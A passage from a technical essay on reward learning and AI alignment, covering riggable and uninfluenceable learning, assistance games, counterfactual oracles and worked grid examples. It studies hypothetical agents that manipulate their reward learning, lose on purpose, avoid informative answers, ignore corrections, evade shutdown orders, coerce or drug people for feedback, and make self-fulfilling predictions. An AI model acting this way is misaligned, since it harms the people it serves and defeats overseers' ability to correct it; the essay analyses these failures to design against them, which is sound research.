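| $\mu_{BB}$ | $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$ | $2R_B$ |
| $\mu_{BD}$ | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ | $0$ |
| $\mu_{DB}$ | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ | $0$ |
| $\mu_{DD}$ | $\tfrac32 R_D - \tfrac12 R_B$ | $2R_D$ |

When the mother says "banker", the child is left with $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{BD}$ at even odds, and the average of their functions is

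$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D\right) + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D\right) = R_B,$$

as it should be. The father's unheard answer drops out because, in an unriggable process, the shifts that he might have caused average to zero.

Sometimes the original environments aren't enough for the theorem to hold. In a variant of the story, the parents write down their answers, the child picks a parent, and then it sees both answers. It now knows which environment it is in. If that is $\mu_{BD}$, the reward function must be $R_B$ when the child picked its mother and $R_D$ when it picked its father, so no single reward function fits the environment. The theorem still holds, but only with the addition of twelve impossible environments, in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written.

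### What the equivalence leaves out

The two processes give the same averages, and therefore the same best policy for the agent, but they average over different reward functions. Under the original process, the child ends the run certain that it should be a banker or certain that it should be a doctor. Under the uninfluenceable process, it ends the run unsure between two mixtures, one of which penalises success as a doctor.

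The equivalence also doesn't remove any manipulation, because the twin behaves exactly as the original does. In the chess player's case, there are two real possibilities: the coin lands heads or it lands tails, whether or not the agent makes the swap. The construction adds two impossible worlds, in which making the swap would change how the coin lands. In the world where the coin would land heads without the swap and tails with it, the twin's reward function is $\tfrac32 R_{\text{white}} - \tfrac12 R_{\text{black}}$. In the opposite world the weights are reversed, and in the two real possibilities the function is an even mixture. Under this description the agent is only learning which of four worlds it lives in, but it still swaps the rewards and loses on purpose. A designer who wants protection from manipulation therefore needs a process that is uninfluenceable over the worlds that could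 really exist, and whose $\eta$ assigns those worlds reward functions that somebody would endorse.

### Unriggability that rests on ignorance

The twins also differ once the agent learns something the designer did not expect. The forum post about the parent's diary showed that one extra piece of information can make an unriggable process riggable. Under $\xi_2$, the child expects 5.5 from asking either parent. If it can read its mother's diary first, then half the time it finds that she will say "banker", asks her, and gets 10. The other half of the time it finds that she will say "doctor", asks its father instead, and expects 5.5. The average is 7.75, so the child would give up as much as 2.25 in reward to read the diary, and reading it raises the child's chance of becoming a banker from 1/2 to 3/4. Under $\xi_1$, the child would learn its career early from the diary, but its expected reward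 would stay at 5.5.

In general, an uninfluenceable process remains unriggable however much the agent learns about the environment. New facts change $P(\mu \mid h_m, \xi)$, but the two-line proof holds for whatever probabilities the agent then has. An influenceable process can become riggable when the agent learns more. Suppose that every environment is deterministic. If the agent's actions made no difference to what it learned in any of them, $\eta$ could assign to each environment whatever the agent learns there, and the process would be uninfluenceable. So an influenceable process must include at least one environment in which the agent's actions change what it learns. An agent that found out it was in that environment could choose among the possible results, unless they happened to have the same average. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* summarizes this by saying that a process is uninfluenceable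 if it is unriggable in all background information about the universe.

This seems to me the best practical reason for preferring the stronger condition.

 An agent that gets better at predicting people loses the ignorance that kept its learning honest.

### Treating the intended reward as a hidden fact

One way to get an uninfluenceable process is to assume that people already have a reward function in mind, and to treat it as a fact about the world and what they say as evidence about it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot. Before play starts, a parameter $\theta$ is drawn at random, and it fixes the reward function for the whole game. Only the human sees $\theta$, but both players know the distribution it was drawn from. On each turn both players see the state of the world, act, see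 what the other did, and receive the same reward, which depends on $\theta$. Researchers now usually call such models assistance games. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) extends them to players who each see only part of the state.

The robot can't alter $\theta$, and its payoff depends on the true value of $\theta$, so it benefits from learning that value and has no reason to adopt a convenient belief instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although neither has teaching or learning as a goal.

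Everitt and colleagues call this approach direct learning. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and a person gives the answer $d$, it updates by Bayes's rule:

$$P(R \mid d, s, a) \propto P(R)\, P(d \mid R, s, a).$$

The last factor, the likelihood, models how people answer. It is the probability of this reply if $R$ were what the person wanted. A direct learner in the child's place would treat the right career as something that neither parent decides. If the child knows that its mother recommends banking to everybody, she is equally likely to say "banker" whichever career is right. Hearing her answer doesn't change the child's beliefs, so the child has no reason to seek it.

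### Three conditions on human answers

A direct learner can't change its reward function, but it can still affect what people tell it. Everitt and colleagues show what incentives it would have regarding those answers if three conditions hold.

- **Answers do not affect the world directly.** They matter only through what the agent does after hearing them. If a foreman's "yes" also unlocked the parts store, an agent that needed parts would want a "yes" whatever the foreman preferred.
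- **Answers carry no news about how the world works.** In the diagram, no arrow runs from the intended reward function to the state of the world. If an owner's tastes had determined what was in the cellar, the agent might question the owner about food in order to learn about the cellar.
- **Answers are not themselves rewarded.** An agent that earned a point for every "thank you" would have a reason to extract them.

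Under the first and third conditions, every path from an answer to a reward passes through the agent's own later actions. By the rule for reading these diagrams, the agent can then have an incentive to influence an answer only to make it more informative. Under the second condition, people's answers can be informative only about the intended reward function, so the agent's only incentive to influence them is to learn more about that function.

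The running example is a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the function, and two other squares let the agent change it itself. An ordinary reward maximiser changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects them all. A direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds.

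Uninfluenceability without these conditions guarantees much less. A commenter under *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines a learning process that, after every history, gives probability 1 to a reward function that counts the human teacher's smiles. The agent cannot influence that function, but it has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that makes them smile.

If a design leaves such functions among the candidates, evidence may not rule them out. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers people who send an agent a large reward to show that something has pleased them. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them, and no observation can refute this. The designer has to exclude that interpretation in advance, or at least make it very improbable.

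### Who supplies the model of human answers

The designer also has to supply the likelihood, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so cannot check whether people's answers match what they want. *Learning and manipulating learning* makes the same point about $\eta$ in general, that observable facts establish preferences only once somebody provides a rule connecting the two.

A common assumption is that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they pick the better option more often when the gap in value is larger. If two options differ in value by $\Delta$, a person picks the better one with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$, where $\beta$ measures the person's reliability. For a gap of 1, this probability is 73% if $\beta = 1$ and 95% if $\beta = 3$. An agent that assumes the wrong $\beta$ will infer too much or too little from a person's choice.

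People who know that a robot is learning from them may not fit such a model. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.54, and the robot starts out treating all values of $\theta$ as equally likely and assumes that the human acts as if no robot were there. If the human makes two paperclips, the robot learns only that $\theta$ is at least one half, so it makes 90 more paperclips, for a total reward of $92 \times 0.54 \approx 49.7$. If the human makes one of each, the robot concludes that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. A human who knows the robot is learning therefore does better to make one of each, even though two paperclips would be worth slightly more on their own.

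An action's meaning therefore depends on what the human would have done if they had different values. The robot's update depends on the human's entire policy as well as on the action it sees, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls a distinctive feature of assistance games. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a faster way to solve these games that doesn't assume the human is rational, though someone still has to specify how the human behaves.

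If an agent's model of how people answer is wrong, the protection can fail even when the agent has no motive to manipulate them. Suppose a robot believes that its owner answers correctly 90% of the time, rushed or not, when in fact a rushed owner says "cook" just to be rid of it. The robot asks during the morning rush because that is quickest, becomes 90% sure that it should cook, and is right half the time. Under the robot's model, its choice of when to ask had no effect on the answer. Everitt and colleagues give the general reason, which is that answers the agent has corrupted need not follow the Boltzmann model. In the discussion under *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, one participant says that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is unbiased in principle but not in practice.

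### When the agent explains a correction away

An agent that weighs answers as evidence can also reject a correction. This is sensible when the correction is mistaken, but dangerous when the agent's own model is wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows the danger with a small game. A hidden parameter is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 if the parameter is 0 and −50 if it is 1, while a safe action is always worth 1. The human knows the parameter and advises the robot. In 10% of games, a sign error makes the robot value the risky action at 2 or 54 instead of 2 or −50. That robot takes the risky action whatever the human advises, because it values both outcomes above the safe action.

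The parameter is 1 and the robot is faulty in 5% of games. Those games contribute $0.05 \times (-50) = -2.5$ to the average, and the other games can contribute at most $0.5 \times 2 + 0.45 \times 1 = 1.45$. Letting the human order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores that order too. When Carey hard-codes obedience to the shutdown order, the human can secure an average of 0.9. But if the robot can also take a route where shutdown orders can't reach it, the faulty robot takes that route.

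Earlier theorems showed that such agents benefit people when they depart from advice, but those theorems assume that the robot's beliefs about the parameter are correct. *Human Control* (2023) proves a different guarantee, that an agent of this kind obeys shutdown requests if it knows the human's values, controls whether it shuts down, knows what the human has observed, and deals with a human who never requests shutdown needlessly. These conditions are sufficient, but weaker ones might be too. However, an agent that meets the first condition already knows what the human wants, and the original reason for asking people was that agents lack this knowledge.

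Corrections can also express something that the agent cannot represent. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) cites earlier work on corrections that fall outside a robot's set of hypotheses and mislead the robot if it incorporates them directly. If a person pushes a robot's arm away from a vase, and none of the robot's candidate reward functions depends on vases, the robot must either dismiss the push as noise or attribute it to the wrong goal.

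*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about whether a person has a utility function at all. Assistance games allow only for uncertainty about which one the person has. In the discussion under *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, one participant thinks that many everyday preferences exist when the agent starts, but that preferences about the long-term future probably don't yet exist in enough detail to act on. Another replies that such values are already implicit in the algorithm that the brain runs, since otherwise people would have no reason to care where their reflection led. If the first participant is right, direct learning has something definite to find about how to tidy a kitchen, but much less about how the world should be in a century. A fixed $\theta$ also does not fit values that change while the agent acts, which are the subject of *AI Alignment with Changing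 and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

### A motive to question people harshly

An agent that wants informative answers can treat people badly, even when its model is correct and there is a definite fact to find. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user to learn more about their preferences. Uninfluenceable learning stops an agent from choosing which reward function it infers, but the agent may still speed up its learning by undesirable means.

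The household robot with three days to work shows the incentive. Suppose its owner already knows whether he wants cooking or tidying, but wants to sleep through the first day. If the robot lets him sleep, it has two days left for the right task and gets a reward of 2. If it wakes him at dawn, it gets 3. He tells it the truth, so the learning is sound, but the robot wakes him if neither candidate reward function takes his sleep into account. Suppose instead that the robot assigns probability one half to functions that subtract 3 for waking him. The expected penalty is then 1.5, which is more than the 1 it would gain, so it lets him sleep. The robot's uncertainty about what he minds protects him here only because the designer included his sleep among the things he might mind.

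## Learning what a default policy would have revealed

A direct learner needs its designer to supply a model of human answers. Counterfactual learning requires less of the designer, who takes any learning process, picks a default policy, and has the agent pursue the reward function that the process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. The agent may act differently, but its actions cannot change what would have happened under the default.

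### Three envelopes

Armstrong and colleagues introduce the idea with an example. Suppose a designer tells a new agent to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote down and put in an envelope an hour ago. If the agent follows this instruction, its learning process is uninfluenceable, because opening the envelope now, later or never doesn't change what was written.

If the designer instead defines the reward function as whatever the envelope contains in an hour, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write down a reward function that is easy to maximize and put it in the envelope itself.

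The designer removes the problem by rewording the instruction, telling the agent to maximise the reward function that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but that note is not evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained. The agent learns more by studying the person who was going to write the note.

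### From a default policy to a reward function

The construction works for any learning process $\rho$. Write $\pi_0$ for the default policy. In an environment $\mu$, the default leads to each complete history with some probability, and $\rho$ gives the probability of each reward function after each history. Averaging over the histories gives

$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

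This rule maps environments to reward functions, as the definition of "uninfluenceable" requires, and it does not depend on the agent's real actions. As before, the agent averages the rule over its beliefs about the environment.

The table shows how the rule depends on the default for the child with two parents. The last column uses a larger version of the example, in which the child can also skip asking, which keeps the odds between the two careers even.

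| Environment | Default: ask mother | Default: ask father | Default: toss a coin for which parent | Default: ask nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu_{BB}$ | $R_B$ | $R_B$ | $R_B$ | even odds |
| $\mu_{BD}$ | $R_B$ | $R_D$ | even odds | even odds |
| $\mu_{DB}$ | $R_D$ | $R_B$ | even odds | even odds |
| $\mu_{DD}$ | $R_D$ | $R_D$ | $R_D$ | even odds |

If the default policy is to ask the mother, then under $\xi_3$, where she is certain to say "banker", the child knows that $R_B$ applies before it has spoken to anyone. When asking her lowers its reward by 1, the original child accepts that loss to hear her answer. The counterfactual child will be a banker whichever parent it visits, so it compares 9 for visiting its mother with 10 for visiting its father, and visits its father. It also has no special reason to read its mother's diary. Under $\xi_2$ it expects 5.5 with or without the diary,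 because its mother's answer determines its reward function even if it never asks her.

The construction also prevents the two manipulations that unriggability allows. If the chess player's default leaves the reward functions alone, then on heads it wants white to win whether or not it made the swap, so it plays to win. If the household robot's default is to wait for its owner's decision, it learns nothing from a coin toss about what he would decide. It then values three days' work on a task picked by the coin at 1.5 and waiting at 2, so it waits.

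### The actual world and the hypothetical one

Everitt and colleagues draw the design as a causal influence diagram with two copies of most nodes. One copy represents the actual world, and the other represents a hypothetical world in which the default policy, which they call the safe policy, chooses every action. Both worlds start in the same state and have the same user, who intends the same reward function. In each world, the user updates the reward function installed in the agent.

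The agent's reward comes from the actual state of the world, scored by the reward function from the hypothetical world. The agent's actions can still change the reward function installed in the actual world, but no arrow runs from that function to the reward, so it can affect the reward only by giving the agent information for its later actions. By the rule for reading these diagrams, the agent's only possible motive for changing the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the hypothetical one.

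The result depends on three assumptions, similar to those that direct learning needs about human answers. The installed function must not affect the world directly, must give no information about how the world works, and must score states of the world regardless of which function is installed. Everitt and colleagues describe how the first two could fail. If other parties can inspect the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. If the user's reaction to a changed function would reveal something useful about the world, the agent may change the function to see that reaction.

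In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the default policy is to go to the user and stay there. If the agent has already explored and learned how the user updates the reward function, it can predict that the default would have led to a function that rewards diamonds, so it collects diamonds.

### An oracle that predicts a world without its answer

An earlier design for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, can count as a version of the same construction. An oracle can still influence the world if people act on its answers. For example, its prediction might come true because people believed it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, use what they call an erasure to remove the oracle's incentive to exert this influence. Occasionally, at random, the setup hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic process then waits for the real outcome, compares it with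 the answer, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer.

Let $F$ be the quantity in question, $o$ the oracle's answer, and $I_E$ a marker that is 1 when an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. A suitable reward is

$$R = -I_E\,(F - o)^2.$$

The expected squared error is smallest when $o$ equals the expected value of $F$. Since only erasures affect the reward, the oracle's best answer is $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer. The default policy here is in effect silence. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) diagrams this oracle using the same kind of paired worlds. The actual world does not affect the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions.

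Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies in this way. When the public reads a prediction, the company's profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would earn 6 without a public prediction, the counterfactual oracle predicts 6, and the company earns 7.8 once the public reads it. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions would get the most reward by predicting 10.5, because $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero on predictions that nobody read, but not on the public ones. This remaining error is a drawback of the design, which predicts what would happen if nobody read the prediction.

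### Choosing the default policy

The designer's choice of default can decide the outcome. Under $\xi_3$, the child becomes a banker if the designer picks "ask the mother" and a doctor if the designer picks "ask the father". The agent can no longer choose its goal by choosing whom to ask, but the designer can, perhaps without noticing. In Armstrong and colleagues' simulations of this example, the default policy is to ask the mother and her answer is taken as correct, though nothing in the construction shows that she is the better judge.

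A useful default policy has to elicit an answer without influencing it. Staying switched off, which seems neutral, works in the envelope example because somebody would write the note anyway. It fails in the child example because nobody would ask either parent, so the agent would have nothing to learn, as the last column of the table shows.

Everitt and colleagues reply that the designer can build the safe policy to exert minimal influence, so its result may be a good indication of what an unmanipulated user wants. The default also doesn't need to perform the agent's task well. A designer could pick one that only questions people, since the agent only has to predict their answers. But the agent would then adopt whatever people would have said under relentless questioning. Tossing a coin between the parents takes both of them into account, but leaves the child split whenever they disagree.

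Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend the construction beyond reward functions to any part of the world that designers would rather an agent did not use as a means to its ends, such as people's political beliefs. The agent scores its actions as if that part had developed without its influence. They consider three ways to fill in the missing development:

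- simulate a default policy, which they consider the most principled but which requires a good model of the whole system;
- apply a rule for how that part of the world tends to change by itself;
- freeze it at its present value. For a reward function, this means scoring the future by the function the agent has now, so the agent does not plan for corrections.

Farquhar and colleagues tried all three on a simulated recommender system whose users grow more interested in whatever it shows them. Without precautions, the system gradually attracts predictable users and makes their tastes even more predictable. They scored it by the preferences users would have had if its recommendations had been random. This slowed the change in users' preferences without meaningful harm to accuracy, and the two less demanding methods did almost as well.

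Preferences still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when the recommendations really were random. An agent with no motive to change people can still change them, and so can a default policy. Removing the motive therefore protects people only if they can withstand unintended influence. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and think it is hard to prove. A direct learner needs no default policy, but its designer makes a comparable choice about how much weight to give each person's answers as evidence.

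### Estimating what would have happened

The agent also has to work out what the default policy would have led to. Everitt and colleagues argue that it can learn this from experience if stable causal mechanisms produce people's updates and work the same way in the actual and counterfactual worlds. They count this as an advantage over direct learning, because the agent can observe people's updates but not their intended reward function.

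The advantage is smaller in the paper's own pseudocode. There, the counterfactual learner starts, like a direct learner, with a prior over intended reward functions and a model of how people's updates depend on them. It infers from the real updates what the user probably intends, then predicts what a user with those intentions would have told the default policy. But it uses the intended function only to make this prediction, so a wrong idea of what the user wants does no harm as long as the prediction is correct.

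Data alone may not be enough for that prediction. According to Farquhar and colleagues, experiments cannot identify the effects their method needs when those effects extend beyond a single time step. The designer has to add assumptions about how actual and hypothetical outcomes are related, which is easier in a simulator than in the real world.

It is hard to learn what a default policy would have revealed because nobody observes both what happened and what would have happened instead. This difficulty arises even in the child's one-turn problem. Suppose thousands of children each ask one parent, and mothers and fathers both say "banker" half the time. The records look the same whether couples always agree, as under $\xi_1$, or answer independently, as under $\xi_2$. But a child who asked its father when its default was to ask its mother needs to know which is true. If couples always agree,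 the father's answer reveals what the mother would have said, but if they answer independently, it gives no information about hers.

The child can avoid the problem by going to its mother. Whenever the agent does what the default policy would have done, it gets the answer that the default would have produced. Erasing the oracle's answers at random intervals has the same effect, but each erasure leaves its users without an answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle that never hides a real answer but plans with a model in which people always see a blank screen. The learning system then has to predict how people react to a blank screen, although its records contain no such case. Holtman suggests relying on occasions when people got an answer to some other question, which told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would.

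The hypothetical world can also contain other agents. If people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first may predict a world in which they read the second one's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again after an erasure. The envelope has the same weakness. If the agent's owners would have switched on another copy of it instead, that copy might have written the note.

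### Corrections that the default would not have prompted

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual learner may ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the default policy. Suppose a robot's default is to stay off, and its owner would then have left a note saying "tidy the house". With the robot running, he sees it throw out the papers on his desk and tells it to leave the desk alone. The robot may understand him and believe that he means it, but it keeps clearing the desk because he would have had no reason to mention the desk if the robot had stayed off.

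This is a serious drawback, because the reason for keeping a person in the loop was to have them correct the agent's own conduct. A default policy that never finds an exploit won't prompt those corrections.

The designer can choose a default policy that gathers more feedback, in which the robot would show its owner a plan every morning and wait for comments. Any objection the owner would have made to those plans then counts as evidence about his values. The designer still has to decide in advance which plans the robot would show him under the default.

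Everitt and colleagues propose letting the user override counterfactual learning if it starts to cause problems. The user can replace the agent's learning process with one that always returns the reward function people have most recently given the agent. The agent has no reason to resist the replacement, because it scores its plans by its present learning process and acts as if nobody will ever replace that process. The override resembles the indifference methods that other designs use, and it depends on the user noticing the problems in time.

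Direct learners can also wrongly ignore corrections, but a better model of the user would fix that. The robot at the desk is not mistaken about its owner, so only a different default policy or the override would make it stop.

### Defining "ask" and "parent"

The formula takes the original learning process as given, so someone has to define it. Armstrong and colleagues point out that if the process consists of asking a parent, then "asking" and "parent" need definitions. They connect this to the symbol grounding problem, which is how to tie symbols to the things they stand for, and leave it unsolved. A child bound by what its mother would have said needs to know whether a voicemail counts as asking and whether a stepmother counts as a mother. If the designer lets the agent settle such points as it goes along, the agent can choose the career by choosing the interpretation.

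Direct learning has the same difficulty, since its designer must specify which events count as a person's answers before the agent can treat them as evidence. The counterfactual oracle handles this difficulty by limiting questions to things its automatic process can measure, such as a company's profit as reported by a source chosen beforehand. Asking it whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if, after an erasure, someone tests the treatment and the result reaches the process that scores the answer.

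## Best policies when the reward is hidden

An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process can't choose its reward function, but it usually has to start work before it knows what that function is. It must therefore balance doing the task with learning more about the reward. Armstrong and colleagues use a small grid version of the example of the child with two parents to compare how this agent and one with a riggable process behave.

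### The child on a grid

The grid is four squares wide and three high.

| | Money | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Father** | **Start** | | **Mother** |
| | **Stethoscope** | | |

The money is worth 10 under the banker function $R_B$ and nothing under the doctor function $R_D$. The stethoscope is worth 1 under $R_D$ and nothing under $R_B$. Every turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward under both. The run ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, or walks into a wall. Entering a parent's square counts as asking that parent, and the first answer permanently determines which function the agent learns. If the agent asks nobody, its learning process gives each function a probability of 1/2.

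The paper's standard agent learns from whichever parent it asks first. The other agent uses the counterfactual construction. Its default policy is to walk east three times, which takes it to its mother and then into the wall. The mother's answer again counts as correct, so it determines the true value of both agents' behaviour.

### Planning over belief states

With its reward function hidden, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a problem in which it can't see everything that its reward depends on. The usual method is to treat the agent's belief state, its current probabilities for everything it cannot see, as part of its situation. This gives an ordinary planning problem, because the agent always knows what it believes. If $x$ is its place and $b$ its belief state, the most it can expect from there on is

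$$V(x,b)=\max_a\Big[\sum_R b(R)\,r_R(x,a)+\sum_o P(o\mid x,b,a)\,V(x',b')\Big].$$

Here $r_R(x,a)$ is this turn's reward under $R$, and $x'$ and $b'$ are the place and belief state that follow action $a$ and observation $o$. The first sum averages over the candidate reward functions, so an agent at even odds treats the money as worth 5. The second sum makes questions worthwhile. An answer brings no reward by itself, but it can move the agent to a belief state from which it can do better.

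On the grid, the agent needs to track only three beliefs about the reward: certainty of $R_B$, certainty of $R_D$, and even odds. Combining these with the twelve places gives 36 states. Armstrong and colleagues trained the agents by Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action in each state leads to. Each run lasted at most ten turns. They repeated the whole training 1,000 times for each case and averaged the results.

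The two agents differ only in how they get from $b$ to $b'$. The counterfactual agent uses everything it knows, whereas the standard agent changes its odds only when a parent speaks, even if it already knows what that parent will say.

### Four cases

| What the agent knows about the answers | Agent | Best policy | Nominal value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Standard | Ask mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 |
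| | Counterfactual | Go straight to the money | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Standard | Ask nobody, take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| | Counterfactual | Go straight to the stethoscope | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Answers are independent | Standard | Ask father and act on his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| | Counterfactual | Ask mother and act on her answer | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Parents always agree | Both | Ask father and act on his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

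In the first case, the counterfactual agent steps north and gets $10 - 0.1 = 9.9$. For the standard agent, the same step is worth only $0.5 \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$, because it hasn't asked anyone. Asking its father and then fetching the stethoscope takes three turns and is worth $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$. Walking to its mother and back to the money takes five turns and is worth $10 - 0.5 = 9.5$, so the agent asks its mother, although it can already predict her answer. Going straight north would have scored 0.4 more under both reward functions, so the agent sacrifices reward with certainty. This happens without relabelling the functions or adding a special penalty.

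When both parents will say "doctor", the counterfactual agent goes south and earns $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. If the standard agent asked either parent, it would be left with $R_D$ and could get at most 0.7. It asks nobody instead, which keeps its odds even and gives the money a nominal value of 4.9. It earns −0.1 under $R_D$, the reward function both parents would have told it to adopt.

With independent answers, the standard agent asks its father because he is nearer. Visiting him and then collecting the right object takes three turns, so it gets 9.7 or 0.7 with equal probability, which averages 5.2. But the mother's answer is the correct one. The parents agree half the time, and the average is then still 5.2. When they disagree, the agent collects something worthless and pays for three turns, so the true value is

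$$0.5 \times 5.2 + 0.5 \times (-0.3) = 2.45.$$

The counterfactual agent walks to its mother and back, which takes five turns, and averages $0.5 \times 9.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 5.0$. When the parents always agree, it doesn't matter which one an agent asks, so both agents take the shorter trip and get 5.2.

When the parents' answers are independent, the comparison between the agents depends on treating the mother's answer as correct. If the father's answer were correct instead, the standard agent's true value would be 5.2 and the counterfactual agent's would be $0.5 \times 5.0 + 0.5 \times (-0.5) = 2.25$. The case where the agent refuses to ask is stronger evidence of a problem, because both parents would have given the same answer and the agent acts against it.

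All of these values can be worked out by hand. In the training runs, an ordinary learning algorithm finds the same policies, though slowly when the answers are independent. This may be partly because the counterfactual agent gains only 0.1 by asking its mother instead of going straight for the money. Since Armstrong and colleagues specified how each agent's beliefs change, the runs can't show whether a system trained in some other way would learn about its reward the way either agent does.

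### When an answer is worth the walk

Even an honest learner doesn't always ask. Let $p$ be the counterfactual agent's probability that its mother would say "banker". If $p$ is above 1/11, its best choice without asking is to go for the money, which gives an expected reward of $10p - 0.1$. If it could learn her answer before moving, without losing any reward, it would expect $9.9p + 0.9(1-p)$. The difference is $1-p$, because the answer helps only if it is "doctor", which has probability $1-p$, and it then raises the reward by 1.

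The trip to the mother adds four turns, which lowers the agent's reward by 0.4. At even odds the answer is worth 0.5, so the agent goes. If it were 70% sure of banking, the answer would be worth only 0.3, so it would go for the money without asking and be wrong three times in ten. If the probability $p$ of banking is below 1/11, the stethoscope is the better guess and the answer is worth $10p$. The agent therefore visits its mother only when $p$ is between 0.04 and 0.6. Skipping the question isn't manipulation. A wrong guess loses little reward here because the stethoscope is worth only 1, and a designer who thought the mistake more serious would have to put that into the reward functions.

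### Why a free question never hurts an uninfluenceable learner

In this example, if asking a question doesn't itself reduce the reward, getting the answer never lowers the expected reward the agent can achieve. The same is true of every uninfluenceable learner, by a standard argument about the value of information.

Let $J(\pi,\mu)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, scored by whatever reward function belongs to $\mu$. Without asking, the agent follows the policy $\pi^*$ that maximises $\sum_\mu b(\mu)J(\pi,\mu)$. Now let it hear an answer $d$, which comes with probability $P(d)$ and changes its beliefs to $b_d$. Then

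$$\sum_d P(d)\max_\pi\sum_\mu b_d(\mu)J(\pi,\mu)\;\ge\;\sum_d P(d)\sum_\mu b_d(\mu)J(\pi^*,\mu)\;=\;\sum_\mu b(\mu)J(\pi^*,\mu).$$

The left side is what the agent expects if it asks, and the right side is what it expects if it doesn't. The inequality holds because the agent can always ignore the answer and follow $\pi^*$. The equality again holds because a Bayesian's future beliefs average out to their present ones.

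The proof assumes that asking the question takes no time, leaves the world and the person unchanged, and closes off none of the agent's options. It also assumes that the agent can act on the answer as it sees fit. "Expects" refers to the agent's own probabilities, so if its model of how people answer is wrong, even a question that meets these conditions can lead it to abandon a good plan.

Uninfluenceability ensures that $J$ doesn't depend on whether the agent asked. With a riggable learner, $J$ can depend on this. When both parents will say "doctor", the standard agent values the step north at 4.9 if it hasn't asked and at −0.1 if it has. Suppose it could ask without spending a turn. After asking, it would fetch the stethoscope for 0.9, so it would give up as much as 4 to avoid hearing the answer. In the banker case, asking would raise its nominal value from 4.9 to 9.9, so it would give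 up as much as 5 to hear the answer. The agent already knows the answer in both cases, so neither figure measures the value of information.

Unriggability is not enough for the guarantee. Suppose the chess player's two reward functions start out swapped, and before the coin toss the agent can ask an umpire to check and correct them. Asking carries no penalty and leaves each function at probability one half. But the agent would then have to win at chess instead of losing on purpose, so it doesn't ask.

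### Asking only what matters

If the same policy is best whatever the answer, the two sides of the inequality are equal and the question has no value. An agent that plans over belief states won't use a turn to ask it, but one that treats learning its reward as a separate job may ask it anyway.

Shah, Freire, Alex and colleagues compared two kinds of agent in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), and Rohin Shah explained the argument in a 2022 interview on the podcast TalkRL. In what he calls reward learning, one module interacts with a person and estimates the reward function, possibly as a probability distribution. It passes the estimate to a second module, which acts to maximise expected reward and can't ask the person anything more. In an assistance game, a single agent does both. It learns about the reward only because it predicts that knowing more will help it act well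 later.

Shah imagines a household robot of the first kind. It sensibly asks what time its owner likes dinner, but later asks what colour he would want if he ever painted the house, and where he would prefer to hide if aliens came from Mars. All of these questions are relevant to the owner's reward function, and the learning module doesn't exclude any of them because only the acting module predicts what is likely to happen. A robot that combines learning and acting can predict that Martians probably won't come, and postpone that question unless there is evidence that they have landed.

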